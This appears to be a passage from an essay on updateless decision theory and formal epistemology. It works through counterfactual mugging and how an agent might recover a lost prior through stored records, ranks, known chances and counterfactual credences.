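The expected gain from paying is −$25 + $2,500 − $5,000 = −$2,525, so the updateless agent refuses, even though the coin is fair and the agent knows it is on Earth. The agent can work out the ratio between the weights of the two Earth worlds from Omega's word that the coin is fair, but it can't work out from that the weight of Lizard World, which it has also lost.

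With a reward of $10,000, paying is right only if Lizard World had a prior probability below about 0.33. With a reward of $1,000,000, that limit falls to just under 0.005. An agent could know the probability of heads exactly and still choose wrongly because its estimate of Lizard World's prior probability was off by one percentage point.

Even these figures overstate the value of paying, since they assume that an agent on Earth was sure to meet Omega. A real agent who had not yet heard of Omega would have thought such a meeting very improbable. If the whole set-up, heads and tails together, had a prior probability of one in a million, a policy of paying was worth about half a cent. A world a thousand times less probable than the set-up would outweigh this if refusing earned more than $4.95 million there. LessWrong's reference entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* accordingly says that updateless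 choice works well in well-defined problems to which the prior gives a high probability.

People who analyse the mugging usually assume that the agent's prior matches the probabilities in the story. Demski considers this a large assumption, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior gives some weight to many strange worlds. One critic replied that agents that condition have the same problem, since one might avoid apples all its life because it suspects that a god will reward it for this after death. Demski answered that such an agent can at least lower the probability of the god as evidence comes in, whereas the updateless agent keeps using its prior probability of Lizard World whatever it observes. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth likewise expects a very early prior to "massively amplify" whatever is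 wrong with it. He thinks that reasonable priors tend to agree eventually as agents learn, but that an agent that never updates doesn't benefit from this.

Another reply is that strange worlds cancel out, since for every race of lizards that rewards refusing, we can imagine another that rewards paying. They cancel exactly only if reward times prior probability is the same for both races. Suppose both races are improbable and each offers $1,000,000. Paying is still right if the prior probability of the lizards who reward refusing was at most about half a percentage point higher than that of the lizards who reward paying. The difference may well be that small, but this is a claim about lost weights, and the agent's posterior gives no support for it.

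Sometimes the weight an agent needs never existed, because the agent had not thought of the world in question. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and SMK, illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One driver, Alice, faces an opponent who can predict her perfectly. A normal opponent will swerve if her policy is never to swerve, but will drive on if her policy is to swerve whenever the opponent drives on. A crazy opponent drives on whatever she does.

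Suppose Alice gains 1 if only her opponent swerves, loses 1 if only she swerves, and loses 10 in a crash. Never swerving is better by 2 against a normal opponent and worse by 9 against a crazy one, so it is the better policy if the prior probability of a crazy opponent was below 2/11, or about 0.18.

Suppose Alice has never heard of crazy opponents and decides never to swerve. She thinks of the possibility only when she sees the other car keep coming, so a complete record of her earlier beliefs would contain no probability for it. Macé, Clifton and SMK propose that she work out what prior she should have had at the start, by her present standards, and follow the best policy under that prior. If it gives even odds that her opponent is crazy, she swerves. A normal opponent who foresees this can keep driving to make her think of the possibility. They accept that risk because an agent that ignored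 every possibility it had originally overlooked would do worse by its present standards.

### The same toss, week after week

Demski's 2024 discussion also includes a repeated mugging. After the agent first pays, Omega returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 in each week for which it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails.

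If the agent pays n times, its expected gain under the prior is n × (10,100h − 100) dollars. Multiplying by n doesn't change the sign, so the threshold is still 1/101, and an agent that should pay once should pay every time. With infinitely many weeks the total would be infinite, so Demski assumes that the agent values later money less. If it values each week's money at 99 percent of the previous week's, paying forever is equivalent to losing $10,000 on tails and gaining $1,000,000 on heads, which is still a ratio of 1 to 100. But a mistake costs more when the choice is repeated. For an agent whose prior was one half, refusing every time has an expected cost of $495,000, compared with $4,950 for refusing once.

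The threshold stays the same only because the utilities add up from week to week. Each payment would have its own threshold if the agent had $500, Omega were going to visit five times, and utility were the logarithm of final wealth, so that each extra dollar mattered less the richer the agent was.

| Payment | Wealth if heads, after this payment | Wealth if tails, after this payment | Prior probability of heads needed |
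|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $10,500 | $400 | 0.07 |
| 2nd | $20,500 | $300 | 0.30 |
| 3rd | $30,500 | $200 | 0.51 |
| 4th | $40,500 | $100 | 0.71 |
| 5th | $50,500 | $0 | None is enough |

With a prior of one half, the agent should pay twice and then stop. Demski gets the same answer from a model in which the two worlds bargain. A rough estimate of the prior is enough to decide on the first payment, but the decision about the third depends on whether the agent's prior for heads was 50 or 51 percent.

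Demski expects many readers who would pay in the first week to feel foolish by the hundredth, having paid $10,000 for a world that never existed. He considers a rule that would let the agent stop paying. At each time t, the agent chooses using the beliefs it would get by conditioning only on what it had learned by some earlier time, and that earlier time moves forward without limit as t grows. The agent therefore eventually acts on every fact it learns, including that the coin landed tails. It also needs fewer lost weights, because it can ignore the worlds it had ruled out by the earlier time.

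The drawback is that the agent no longer follows a single plan. While it still holds its original prior, it would want to stop its later self from switching to newer beliefs. Demski uses the rule to argue that an agent that never gives up its original prior may fail to learn. He does not propose the rule as a requirement of rationality.

### Who gets the gain

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, written no later than May 2018, Demski distinguishes cases by who benefits when an agent chooses from an earlier point of view. He calls a case "all-upside" if the agent making the decision gets the gain, and "mixed-upside" if the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, and Demski notes that whether paying has higher expected value there depends entirely on the prior.

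His example of an all-upside case is a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it predicts that the agent will also take an open box containing $1,000. In the variant, called agent simulates predictor, the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before it chooses. Once it knows what is in the closed box, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. But the predictor can foresee that such an agent will take both, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that decides to take only the closed box without working out the prediction gets $1,000,000. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* describes this as a problem in which extra computing power seems to hurt.

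The agent doesn't need any lost weights here. Deciding early brings $999,000 more in every world, so Δ is always positive and the sum is positive for every prior. A commenter objected that the gain goes to a different possible self here too, since the agent that finds a full box and the agent that finds an empty one are in different worlds. Demski agreed, and restated the distinction in terms of which worlds a choice rules out. An all-upside choice replaces a worse world with a better one, while a mixed-upside choice makes one world worse to improve another.

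The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which Chris Leong and cousin_it devised independently, resembles the mugging, but the agent can gain in both worlds. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays nets $9,900 in either world, and one that always refuses gets nothing. If these are the only two policies, always paying is better under any prior.

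But the agent could also pay on one side and refuse on the other.

| Policy | Result if heads | Result if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |

Always paying is the best of the four policies if the prior probability of heads was between 1/101 and 100/101. Outside that range, the agent does better by refusing on the side it thought almost certain. So the prior is irrelevant only if the agent must respond the same way to both results, for instance because it reasons identically about each. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* changes the stakes so that Omega asks for $1 and does $1,000,000 of damage to an agent that would have refused on the other side. Always paying is then best for every prior that gave each side more than about one chance in a million.

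Someone who cares only about the actual world can accept all this and still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, because in the actual world an agent that pays in the mugging loses $100, while one that always pays in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma gets $9,900.

Demski adds that the prior can be unclear even when the agent has forgotten nothing. Suppose Omega uses a logical coin, a mathematical fact in place of a coin toss. Omega shows the agent a number close to 10¹⁰⁰ and says that the number is not prime, but that if it had been, an agent willing to pay $100 now would have received $10,000. Demski asks how many of the simple tests for primes the agent should take into account. About one number in 230 near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime, which is below the threshold of 1/101, so an agent that uses only the number's size should refuse. If the agent also takes into account that the number is odd,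 the probability rises to one in 115, and it should still refuse. If it then adds that the number is not divisible by three, the probability rises to about one in 77, and it should pay.

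## Stored records of earlier credences and known chances

An agent loses its old credences only if it overwrites the prior with the posterior. It can instead store the prior and a list of what it has learned, and compute a posterior whenever it needs one.

Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, surveys rules of this kind, which philosophers have discussed since the 1950s. They share the formula

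cr(H) = up(H | E),

where cr is the agent's present credence, or degree of belief, and E is all the evidence it has now. The function up is its "ur-prior". Some philosophers take this to be what the agent actually believed at the start, and others what it ought to believe with no evidence. A record can supply only what the agent actually believed.

As long as the agent makes no mistakes and forgets nothing, the formula gives the same answers as conditioning step by step. Meacham is interested partly in agents that do make mistakes. Suppose Nora, who began with 0.3 for the coat, 0.2 for the kitchen, 0.4 for the car and 0.1 for the office, hears that the key is in the house and carelessly gives the coat and the kitchen 0.5 each instead of 0.6 and 0.4. If she has kept only the new figures, every later update will start from them, but if she has kept her prior, her next calculation will start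 from 0.3 and 0.2 and won't repeat the mistake. If the person who told her was wrong, she can also remove the report from her list of evidence, which returns her credence in the car to 0.4.

A stored prior preserves every ratio of probabilities, including those between excluded and remaining worlds, so the agent can use it for any choice to which the updateless formula applies. The drawback is its size. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions distinguish more than a billion worlds, and the agent must store a probability for each unless it has a rule that generates them.

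### Belief states that keep excluded worlds

An agent's current beliefs can also retain information about the worlds it has excluded. In 1988 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed doing this with ranks, which are whole numbers in the simplest case. The agent does not disbelieve a world of rank 0 at all, and a higher rank means firmer disbelief. A statement has the rank of the lowest-ranked world in which it is true, and the agent believes the statement if its negation has a rank above 0.

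Spohn first tried ordering worlds without numbers. Suppose an agent orders the places the key might be, from most to least plausible, as car, coat, kitchen, office. When it learns that the key is in the house, it moves the house worlds (coat and kitchen) to the front and otherwise keeps the order, which gives coat, kitchen, car, office. An agent that began with coat, car, kitchen, office ends up with the same ordering, so the new ordering doesn't determine the old one. Spohn concluded that the distances between worlds matter as well as their order.

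With ranks, the agent must also decide how firmly to accept the news. Here it accepts "in the house" with firmness 4.

| World: the key is in the | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| coat | 1 | 0 |
| kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| car | 0 | 4 |
| office | 3 | 7 |

The agent shifts the house worlds together until the lowest has rank 0, and the outside worlds together until the lowest has rank 4. The office stays three ranks below the car in plausibility, and the kitchen one rank below the coat. These distances can affect what the agent concludes later. *Ranking Theory*, by Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, describes an agent that at first doubts that Tweetie is a penguin. It learns that Tweetie is a bird and then, to its surprise, that Tweetie is a penguin. Throughout, it has ranked flying penguins three places below flightless ones in plausibility, so it now concludes that Tweetie can't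 fly.

Spohn proved that updates of this kind are reversible. To reverse the one in the table, the agent lowers the ranks of the outside worlds until the car has rank 0, and raises those of the house worlds until the coat has rank 1. But the agent has to know that the coat's old rank was 1, and it can't work this out from the new ranks. The car's new rank of 4 reflects how firmly the agent accepted the news, and would have been the same if the agent had once thought the car far less plausible than the coat. If the agent accepts the news with complete certainty, even the difference in rank between the car and the office is lost, because both get an infinite rank.

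Ranks are also too coarse for counterfactual mugging. Spohn explains why they behave so much like probabilities by treating each rank as an order of magnitude. Raising the rank by one multiplies the probability by an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than any ordinary positive fraction. On this reading, prior probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005 both have rank 0, although the agent should pay Omega at 0.5 and refuse at 0.005.

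Spohn suggests combining ranks with ordinary probabilities. One way to do this is to keep probabilities in layers, often called lexicographic probability. The top layer holds the agent's current beliefs, and the agent uses a lower layer only when supposing something that has probability zero in every layer above. After Nora hears that the key is in the house, her top layer has 0.6 for the coat and 0.4 for the kitchen, and her second layer has 0.8 for the car and 0.2 for the office. Tom has the same top layer, but his second layer has 0.1 for the car and 0.9 for the office. Their beliefs therefore still differ, although ordinary conditioning would have made them identical.

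In the formula P = aQ + (1 − a)R, the top layer is Q and the second is R. Only a, the prior probability of the evidence, is missing. If the evidence excludes m worlds, conditioning erases m numbers, and the layers preserve m − 1 of them. The missing number is the ratio between the total prior probability of the excluded worlds and that of the remaining ones. In counterfactual mugging, conditioning erases only this ratio, so the layers preserve none of the erased information. The top layer gives tails probability 1 and the second gives heads probability 1, whatever the agent's prior for the coin was.

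Popper measures have the same gap. They take conditional probability as basic, so Nora can give the car a probability of 0.8 on the supposition that the key is outside, which itself has probability zero. But on the supposition that the key is in either the car or the coat, she now gives the car zero, so she can't tell that she once thought the car more likely than the coat. She could instead give the outside worlds an infinitesimal total probability ε, with 0.8ε for the car and 0.2ε for the office. The ratio of car to coat would then be infinitesimal, when it used to be 4 to 3. With either method, as after a Jeffrey update, she can rebuild her whole prior if she also remembers the 0.5 she used to give "in the house".

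### Keeping only the ratio a choice will need

An agent that knows which choice is coming can store much less. Before the toss, it can write down that heads and tails are equally likely, or just that the probability of heads is above the threshold of 1/101, and then forget the rest of its prior.

An agent that keeps learning has to update its stored ratio. Suppose Nora expects a choice that depends on the car and notes that the car had 0.8 times the probability of the house (0.4 against 0.5). She then learns that the key isn't in the kitchen. Only the coat remains, with a prior of 0.3, so the ratio she needs is now 0.4/0.3, or 1.33. She can get it by dividing 0.8 by 0.6, the probability she gave the coat just before she ruled out the kitchen, but only if she does so before she forgets the 0.6.

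| What the agent keeps | Ratios among excluded worlds | Ratio of excluded to remaining worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Prior and evidence, separately | All | Yes |
| Ranks | Distances in rank only | No, unless it also notes the old rank |
| Layered or Popper-style probabilities | All within a layer | No, unless it also notes the evidence's old probability |
| One ratio for a foreseen choice | None | That one only |

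A single stored ratio doesn't help with a choice the agent didn't foresee. An agent that stored only the odds of heads, and later remembers the lizards who reward refusal, has no stored probability for Lizard World. Still, an agent with limited memory has to discard something. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, holds that an ideally rational agent would never forget, but that creatures like us may do well to store only what we expect to need. Few people would expect to need the probability of a world they have just ruled out.

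### When the agent is unsure what it believed

Someone may remember only vaguely how likely they thought heads was. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) gives a rule for choosing that covers this situation, though he developed it for another purpose. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had discussed cases such as Satan's apple, in which Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple and she must leave Eden if she takes infinitely many. Each piece seems worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all. If she could commit herself to stopping at some point, she would stay in Eden with most of the apple. They argued that such disasters don't count against a theory of choice, because they happen only to agents that can't bind themselves in advance.

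Meacham replied that other theories avoid the disasters without any binding, and constructed one that he calls cohesive decision theory. It tells the agent to do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do, judged by its initial credences. This is close to the updateless formula. In a second version, Meacham replaces the initial credences with the agent's present opinion about what they were:

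CoEU₂(S) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : S) × u(wⱼ).

S is a strategy, which gives an act for every decision the agent might face. Each icᵢ is a set of credences the agent may have started with, and cr(icᵢ) is how confident it now is that it started with icᵢ. icᵢ(wⱼ : S) is the probability those credences give to world wⱼ if the agent follows S, and u(wⱼ) is the agent's present utility for that world. The colon can be read causally or evidentially, and the calculation below uses the evidential reading.

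Suppose an agent that has seen tails is 70 percent confident that it initially gave heads a probability of 0.5, and 30 percent confident that it gave heads 0.005. The average is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.005 = 0.3515,

well above 1/101. Paying has an expected gain of 10,100 × 0.3515 − 100, or about $3,450, so the agent pays. It would pay even if it were only 1 percent confident in the 0.5.

The agent has to average the candidate priors before conditioning on tails, because afterwards each candidate gives heads probability zero, and so would any average of them. It also has to average probabilities rather than odds. The two candidates put the odds of heads at 1 to 1 and 1 to 199. An agent that averaged these odds would pay once its confidence in the 1-to-1 candidate passed half a percent, whereas Meacham's formula requires roughly 1 percent.

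The two versions of the theory can require different actions. If the agent's initial credence in heads was in fact 0.005, a policy of paying was worth −$49.50, so the agent should refuse under the first version. It should pay under the second, because it thinks its initial credence was more likely 0.5. An agent whose memory fails can follow the first version only by luck.

Meacham also considers three readings of "initial credences". Using the first credences the agent ever had seems arbitrary to him. He finds it more attractive to use the ur-prior, understood as what the agent ought to believe without evidence. A third reading, which he credits to Dennis Whitcomb, uses the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's position. A diary could be direct evidence only of the first credences the agent actually had.

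According to *person moments make sense of anthropics*, the credences of a past self are "just another source of information". On that view, the agent should weigh such a diary as it would a report from anyone else. It needs some opinion about how reliable the diary is, and some opinion about its own past before it reads the entry.

### Known chances

An agent that doesn't know what it used to believe about a coin toss may still know that the coin was fair. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, David Lewis asks readers to imagine a coin tossed at noon. They are sure that it has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, so before noon they should be 50 percent confident of heads. This holds even if they hear that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, provided they remain certain about the chance. In the afternoon, a fairly reliable witness reports that the coin landed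 heads. They should then be nearly certain of heads, but they remain just as sure that the chance just before noon was 50 percent.

The belief about the chance therefore survives the evidence that wipes out the credence. Lewis's Principal Principle turns it back into a number:

C(A | X and E) = x.

C is any reasonable initial credence function, X is the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and E is any further evidence that is compatible with X and "admissible" at t. Lewis doesn't fully define admissible evidence in his questionnaire, but he gives examples. The coin's past record is admissible because it bears on the result only through the chance, while news of the result is inadmissible. An agent facing Omega can set aside the news that the coin landed tails, keep its belief that the chance of heads was 0.5, and use 0.5 as the weight of heads.

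An agent that goes back to an earlier chance has to choose the right time, since chances change. Lewis imagines someone in a labyrinth whose chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42 percent at 11:00, 26 percent at 11:30 and 78 percent at 11:45. She gets there at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100 percent. Similarly, once Omega's coin has landed tails, the chance of heads is zero. Even if the agent knew the chances at every moment, it could not work out from them alone which moment it should go back to.

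The agent may also be unsure of the chance. In Lewis's last question, the reader divides their credence among three hypotheses about the chance of heads. Their credence in heads should be the average of the three chances, weighted by their credence in each hypothesis. Suppose the coin then lands tails.

| Chance of heads | Credence before the toss | Credence after tails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.355 |
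| 35% | 0.22 | 0.376 |
| 80% | 0.51 | 0.268 |
| Average chance | 0.62 | 0.524 |

Tails is evidence against the hypothesis that favoured heads, so an agent that averages the chances of heads using its present credences gets 0.524 instead of its original 0.62. It can correct this as the doctor did with the test result, by dividing the last column by the probability of tails under each hypothesis (0.5, 0.65 and 0.2) and rescaling. This gives the original credences of 0.27, 0.22 and 0.51.

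This method gives the agent the coin's chance of landing heads, which may differ from the agent's earlier credence. Suppose that before the toss, a very reliable friend who could foresee the result told the agent that the coin would land tails. The agent's credence in heads fell to 0.005, while the chance stayed at 0.5. The agent should refuse to pay Omega if it should act on its credence just before the toss, but should pay if it should act on the chance. The friend's tip was inadmissible evidence, so the agent did nothing wrong by having a credence that differed from the chance.

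Other agents depart from known chances without any such excuse, and so violate the Principal Principle. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) points out that Lewis's original version applies only at the very start of an agent's life, before the agent has any evidence. It constrains what the agent's first credences should have been. A record of the chance is therefore good evidence of what a reasonable agent would have believed, but weaker evidence of what this agent did believe.

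A complete match between credences and chances may even be impossible. In *Unprincipled*, Belot (2024) studies theories on which facts about chance are just facts about patterns in what happens, such as how often coins land heads. He represents each world as an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and considers five simple theories that assign chances to these worlds. Under each, no prior that a computer could calculate satisfies even a weak version of Lewis's principle. If one of these theories were right, any agent with a computable prior would have disagreed with the chances somewhere, and no list of chances could reproduce its prior exactly.

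Nesov's own version of the mugging raises a further difficulty, because its coin is deterministic. If the state of the world before the toss settled that the coin would land tails, on a strict view the chance of heads was zero all along, and the principle gives heads no weight. Lewis thought that real coins are chancy, partly because air resistance depends on chance events in the chemical bonds between the coin and the air, and he offered radioactive decay as an example for anyone who doubted it. Someone who identifies chance with frequency can still say that a deterministic coin had a one-half chance of heads, if similar coins land heads half the time. But many excluded worlds have no known chance of either kind. For example, Nora knows of no chance that she left her key at the office, and an agent wondering about Lizard World has no known chance to use either.

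### Lost and forged records

In 2003, Frank Arntzenius described a case in which an agent's memories become useless even though they don't change. Wolfgang Schwarz retells it in his talk *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*. A fair coin decides which of two paths a traveller takes to Shangri-La, the mountains on heads and the sea on tails. Nobody who still knows which way they came may enter, so if the traveller comes by the sea, the guardians replace those memories with memories of mountains. The coin lands heads. On the way, the traveller sees mountains and is certain of heads. After she arrives, her memories are still genuine, but she would have had the same ones if she had come by the sea.

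Arntzenius thinks the traveler's credence in heads should go back to one half. Conditioning can't take it there, since she has already given heads probability 1 and tails probability 0, but she can restore it if she has stored her prior separately. Her prior for heads was 0.5, and her present evidence, that she seems to remember mountains, was certain on either path, so conditioning the prior on that evidence alone leaves heads at 0.5. But if her list of evidence still includes "I am walking through the mountains", she stays certain of heads. Storing the prior doesn't determine which evidence she should condition it on.

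Schwarz says she should stay certain. His follow-up, *What if I went by the Sea?*, restates this view and adds that what a traveller who did come by the sea should believe depends on exactly what the guardians replaced. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* extends the point to other agents whose evidence now reveals less than it once did. Suppose you build an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat and switch it on. You and the duplicate now have the same experiences and apparent memories, so on a common view your evidence no longer favours your being the original. Schwarz says you should stay confident that you are the original, because you knew in advance what would happen and never regarded it as a reason to doubt who you were.

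Schwarz also gives a betting argument, using a version of the case in which you copy your whole body and its surroundings. On Monday you pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if you ever went to school. By Saturday you are unsure whether you are the copy, who never went to school, and you sell the ticket back for 60 cents. You have lost 30 cents, a loss you could have foreseen. Someone who accepts the common view can reply that people who lose information often lose money. Schwarz answers that nothing in the story forces you to lose any, since you could have kept your belief.

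By the same reasoning, an agent could keep the belief that it once gave heads a probability of 0.5, even after losing every note and forgetting the occasion. In *Memory, Belief and Time*, Weatherson (2015) defends the related view that an agent can retain facts about the past as evidence, rather than having to infer them from how things seem now. For example, he knows that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, though he remembers neither the event nor learning of it.

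None of this helps an agent that has also lost the belief. Some philosophers object that rationality can't require conditioning, because an agent may have no access to its earlier credences. Schwarz replies that the rule describes how one state of belief should develop into the next, and that an agent doesn't have to look up its old credences and revise them to follow it. The later state need not contain any information about the earlier one. If he is right, an agent can follow the rule perfectly all its life and still be unable to find out what its prior was.

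False memories are harder to deal with than forgetting. In another of Schwarz's examples, a treasure is in a red, a green or a blue chest, and you think each equally likely. You see inside the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure on either day, someone puts you overnight into the state you would have been in if the chest had been empty. On Wednesday you seem to remember two empty chests wherever the treasure is. Schwarz thinks that you should stay at one third for each chest, as if you had learned nothing. If only genuine memories counted as evidence, your credence in blue should rise from one third to at least one half in every case, and you could have predicted the rise on Sunday.

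A forged note about a prior works the same way. Suppose the agent finds an entry in its notebook giving heads 0.5. Before reading it, the agent thought its old credence was equally likely to have been 0.5 or 0.005. It also thought there was one chance in ten that someone who wants its $100 had got hold of the notebook and would have written 0.5 regardless. Its confidence that the old credence was 0.5 should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 percent. If it had been certain that the forger got hold of the notebook, the entry would be no evidence and its confidence would stay at 50 percent. The agent pays Omega in both cases because the threshold for paying is so low. If the threshold were closer to even, the forger could change what the agent does.

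Many agents never had a number to write down, but their past behaviour may still limit what their credences could have been. If someone once paid $2 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads, and cared only about the expected amount of money, their credence in heads was at least 0.02, which is enough to settle the mugging. Ranks can also be inferred from behaviour. Kern-Isberner and colleagues report that if an agent gives up beliefs one after another in the way ranking theory prescribes, the pattern determines all its ranks except for the unit of measurement. But someone has to observe this pattern before the evidence arrives. Anyone who starts afterwards will measure the new ranks, from which they can still tell how much less plausible the agent found the office than the car, but not how it once compared the car with the coat.

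## Asking what one would have believed without the evidence

An agent with no record of its prior and no known chance to rely on can still ask what it would have believed about heads if it had never learned that the coin landed tails. Philosophers of science have argued over such questions since 1980, when Clark Glymour raised a puzzle about evidence scientists already know.

### The problem of old evidence

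Newton's theory of gravitation explained the tides, which seems to support the theory even if people already knew how the tides behave. On the usual Bayesian account, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if conditioning on E raises the probability of H. But if P(E) is already 1, then P(H | E) = P(H), so E gives H no support. Nearly certain evidence can give only a little support, because Jeffrey proves that conditioning on E can't change the probability of H by more than the probability that E is false. If E is already 99.9 percent certain, conditioning on it can change the probability of H by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

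To measure the support, the agent needs a prior in which E was still uncertain. Under the formula P = aQ + (1 − a)R, the prior probability of H was aQ(H) + (1 − a)R(H), so learning E raised it by

(1 − a) × (Q(H) − R(H)).

Conditioning erases both a and R(H). Nora and Tom have both learned that the key is in the house, and both now give "the key is in the coat or the car" a probability of 0.60. The news lowered Nora's probability from 0.70 and raised Tom's from 0.15, so it was evidence against the statement for Nora and in favor of it for Tom. Neither can tell from their current beliefs whether the news raised or lowered their probability.

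Colin Howson proposed measuring support using the credences the scientist would have had without knowing E. Critics object that there is often no definite fact about what those credences would have been.

One difficulty is deciding what to remove along with E. Suppose Nora believes "the key is in the house" and "the cleaner came today". She could also list her beliefs as "the key is in the house" and "if the key is in the house, the cleaner came today", since each list implies the other. If she deletes "the key is in the house", she still believes that the cleaner came if she uses the first list, but not if she uses the second.

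She could instead imagine what would have happened if nobody had told her about the key. But then she would have kept looking, and she might have phoned the office and learned that the key wasn't there. Her credence that it was there would then have been zero, not the 0.1 she is trying to recover.

Taken literally, Howson's question also gives the wrong answer in counterfactual mugging. Omega asks for money only if the coin lands tails. If the agent had not learned that the coin landed tails, the most likely reason is that it landed heads, and Omega might then have arrived with $10,000 and an explanation, leaving the agent certain of heads. The agent wants the credence it would have had if it knew about the game but not the result. In Nesov's story, the agent was never in that position, because it first heard of the game after the toss.

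Jeffrey's own solution to Glymour's puzzle needs no counterfactual credences. It builds on Daniel Garber's suggestion that Newton discovered a logical fact, that his theory implies the truth about the tides. Newton hadn't known this before, so learning it could raise the theory's probability. Jeffrey proves that it does if Newton wasn't already sure that the theory implied nothing false about the tides, and if merely learning that it implied something about them didn't make him doubt the theory more. This may explain how old evidence supports a new theory, but it doesn't help an updateless agent, because the agent needs the weights of the worlds in which E is false, and those worlds still have probability zero.

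Even if the counterfactual question has no exact answer, it may have a rough one. Jeffrey thinks people's beliefs seldom fix exact probabilities, and represents a state of belief by a set of probability functions. For example, someone who gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.8 may have settled only that the probability of both together is between 0.1 and 0.3. Similarly, an agent might conclude that it would have given heads a probability between 0.02 and 0.9. That range is enough to decide to pay Omega, but not to settle a mugging with equal stakes.

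### What the agent should have believed

What an agent would have believed without the evidence depends on accidents, so the agent may do better to ask what it should have believed. Meacham considers both questions when he discusses how to read "initial credences" in his cohesive decision theory. He discusses three readings, and each requires the agent to find out something different.

| Reading of "initial credences" | What the agent has to find out |
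|---|---|
| The first credences it actually had | A fact about its own early psychology |
| The ur-prior, the credences it ought to have with no evidence | Which beliefs are rational without evidence |
| The initial credences of an ideal subject in its situation | What makes a subject ideal, and which of the agent's circumstances that subject shares |

On the first reading, a human agent would have to investigate its own infancy, when it had no opinion about Omega. The second reading requires no memory of past beliefs, but the agent must know what its evidence is. To get the weight of heads just before the toss, it would condition the ur-prior on everything it knew at that point. The third reading depends on how much of the agent's situation the ideal subject shares. A subject who has only the agent's concepts may start with a different prior from one who can think of every possibility.

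An agent's choice can depend on whether it uses the credence it had or the one it should have had. Suppose an agent knew that the coin was fair but irrationally gave heads a credence of 0.005. It should refuse to pay if it uses that credence, but pay if it uses the one it should have had. In his survey of ur-priors, Meacham discusses agents who have violated the Principal Principle in this way, and he finds it more natural for them to correct the mistake than to carry it forward.

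The survey also mentions two other ways to understand an ur-prior. On the first, an ur-prior is any function that always gives the agent's credences when conditioned on the agent's evidence. This doesn't help an agent that knows only its posterior and its evidence, because every prior of the form aQ + (1 − a)R meets that condition. The second identifies the ur-prior with the agent's evidential standards, meaning its views about what any body of evidence would support. An agent may still have these after it has forgotten its prior. Nora could list the clues she had before she heard that the key was in the house, and ask what those clues support. This question is clearer than Howson's because it doesn't depend on whom she would have phoned. But she has to answer it with her present standards, which may have changed since she started looking.

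According to Meacham, objective Bayesians hold that all agents have the same ur-prior, while subjective Bayesians allow agents to have different ones. If the objective view is right, an agent that has lost its prior can rebuild it from its list of evidence, and so can anyone else with the list. But they first have to work out what the ur-prior is, usually by appealing to symmetry or simplicity.

On the subjective view, rationality rules out some priors but permits many. An agent that asks what it should have believed therefore gets a range of answers, which only its own history can narrow. Jeffrey, himself a subjectivist, denies that this makes belief arbitrary. He remarks that no law forbids wearing chain mail on city buses, yet the buses are not full of people in armour. Most people likewise form the beliefs that seem reasonable to them, and they often agree. They would probably agree about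 a coin that has shown no sign of bias, but they have no shared habits of judgment about Lizard World.

Vanessa Kosoy defends the subjective view on different grounds in a comment on Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). She argues that agents with a given prior tend to do well in the kinds of universe that the prior assigns high probability, and that no prior does best in every universe. Dai had said he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary.

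### Noticing a new possibility

The prior an agent should have had may include worlds it had never thought of. *Open-minded updatelessness* calls an agent's priors open-minded if, whenever the agent notices a new possibility, it replaces them with the priors it now thinks it should have had at the start.

In the earlier game of Chicken, a normal opponent drives on only if Alice would swerve in response, and a crazy one always drives on. In the original version, she gets 0 if only her opponent swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. Let p be the prior probability that her opponent is crazy.

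| Alice's policy | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy opponent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never swerve | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if the opponent drives on | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is better when −1 is greater than −10p, so when p is above 1/10. The 2/11 threshold calculated earlier applies if Alice gains 1 instead of 0 when only her opponent swerves.

Alice planned never to swerve and had never considered that her opponent might be crazy. When she sees the other car keep coming, she observes something and also thinks of a new possibility. Conditioning could handle only the observation, and here it can't even do that, because she was certain that her opponent was normal and would swerve. What she sees therefore had probability zero, and conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. She first has to add crazy opponents to her list of possibilities and assign a prior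 to the longer list, as if she had not yet seen the car.

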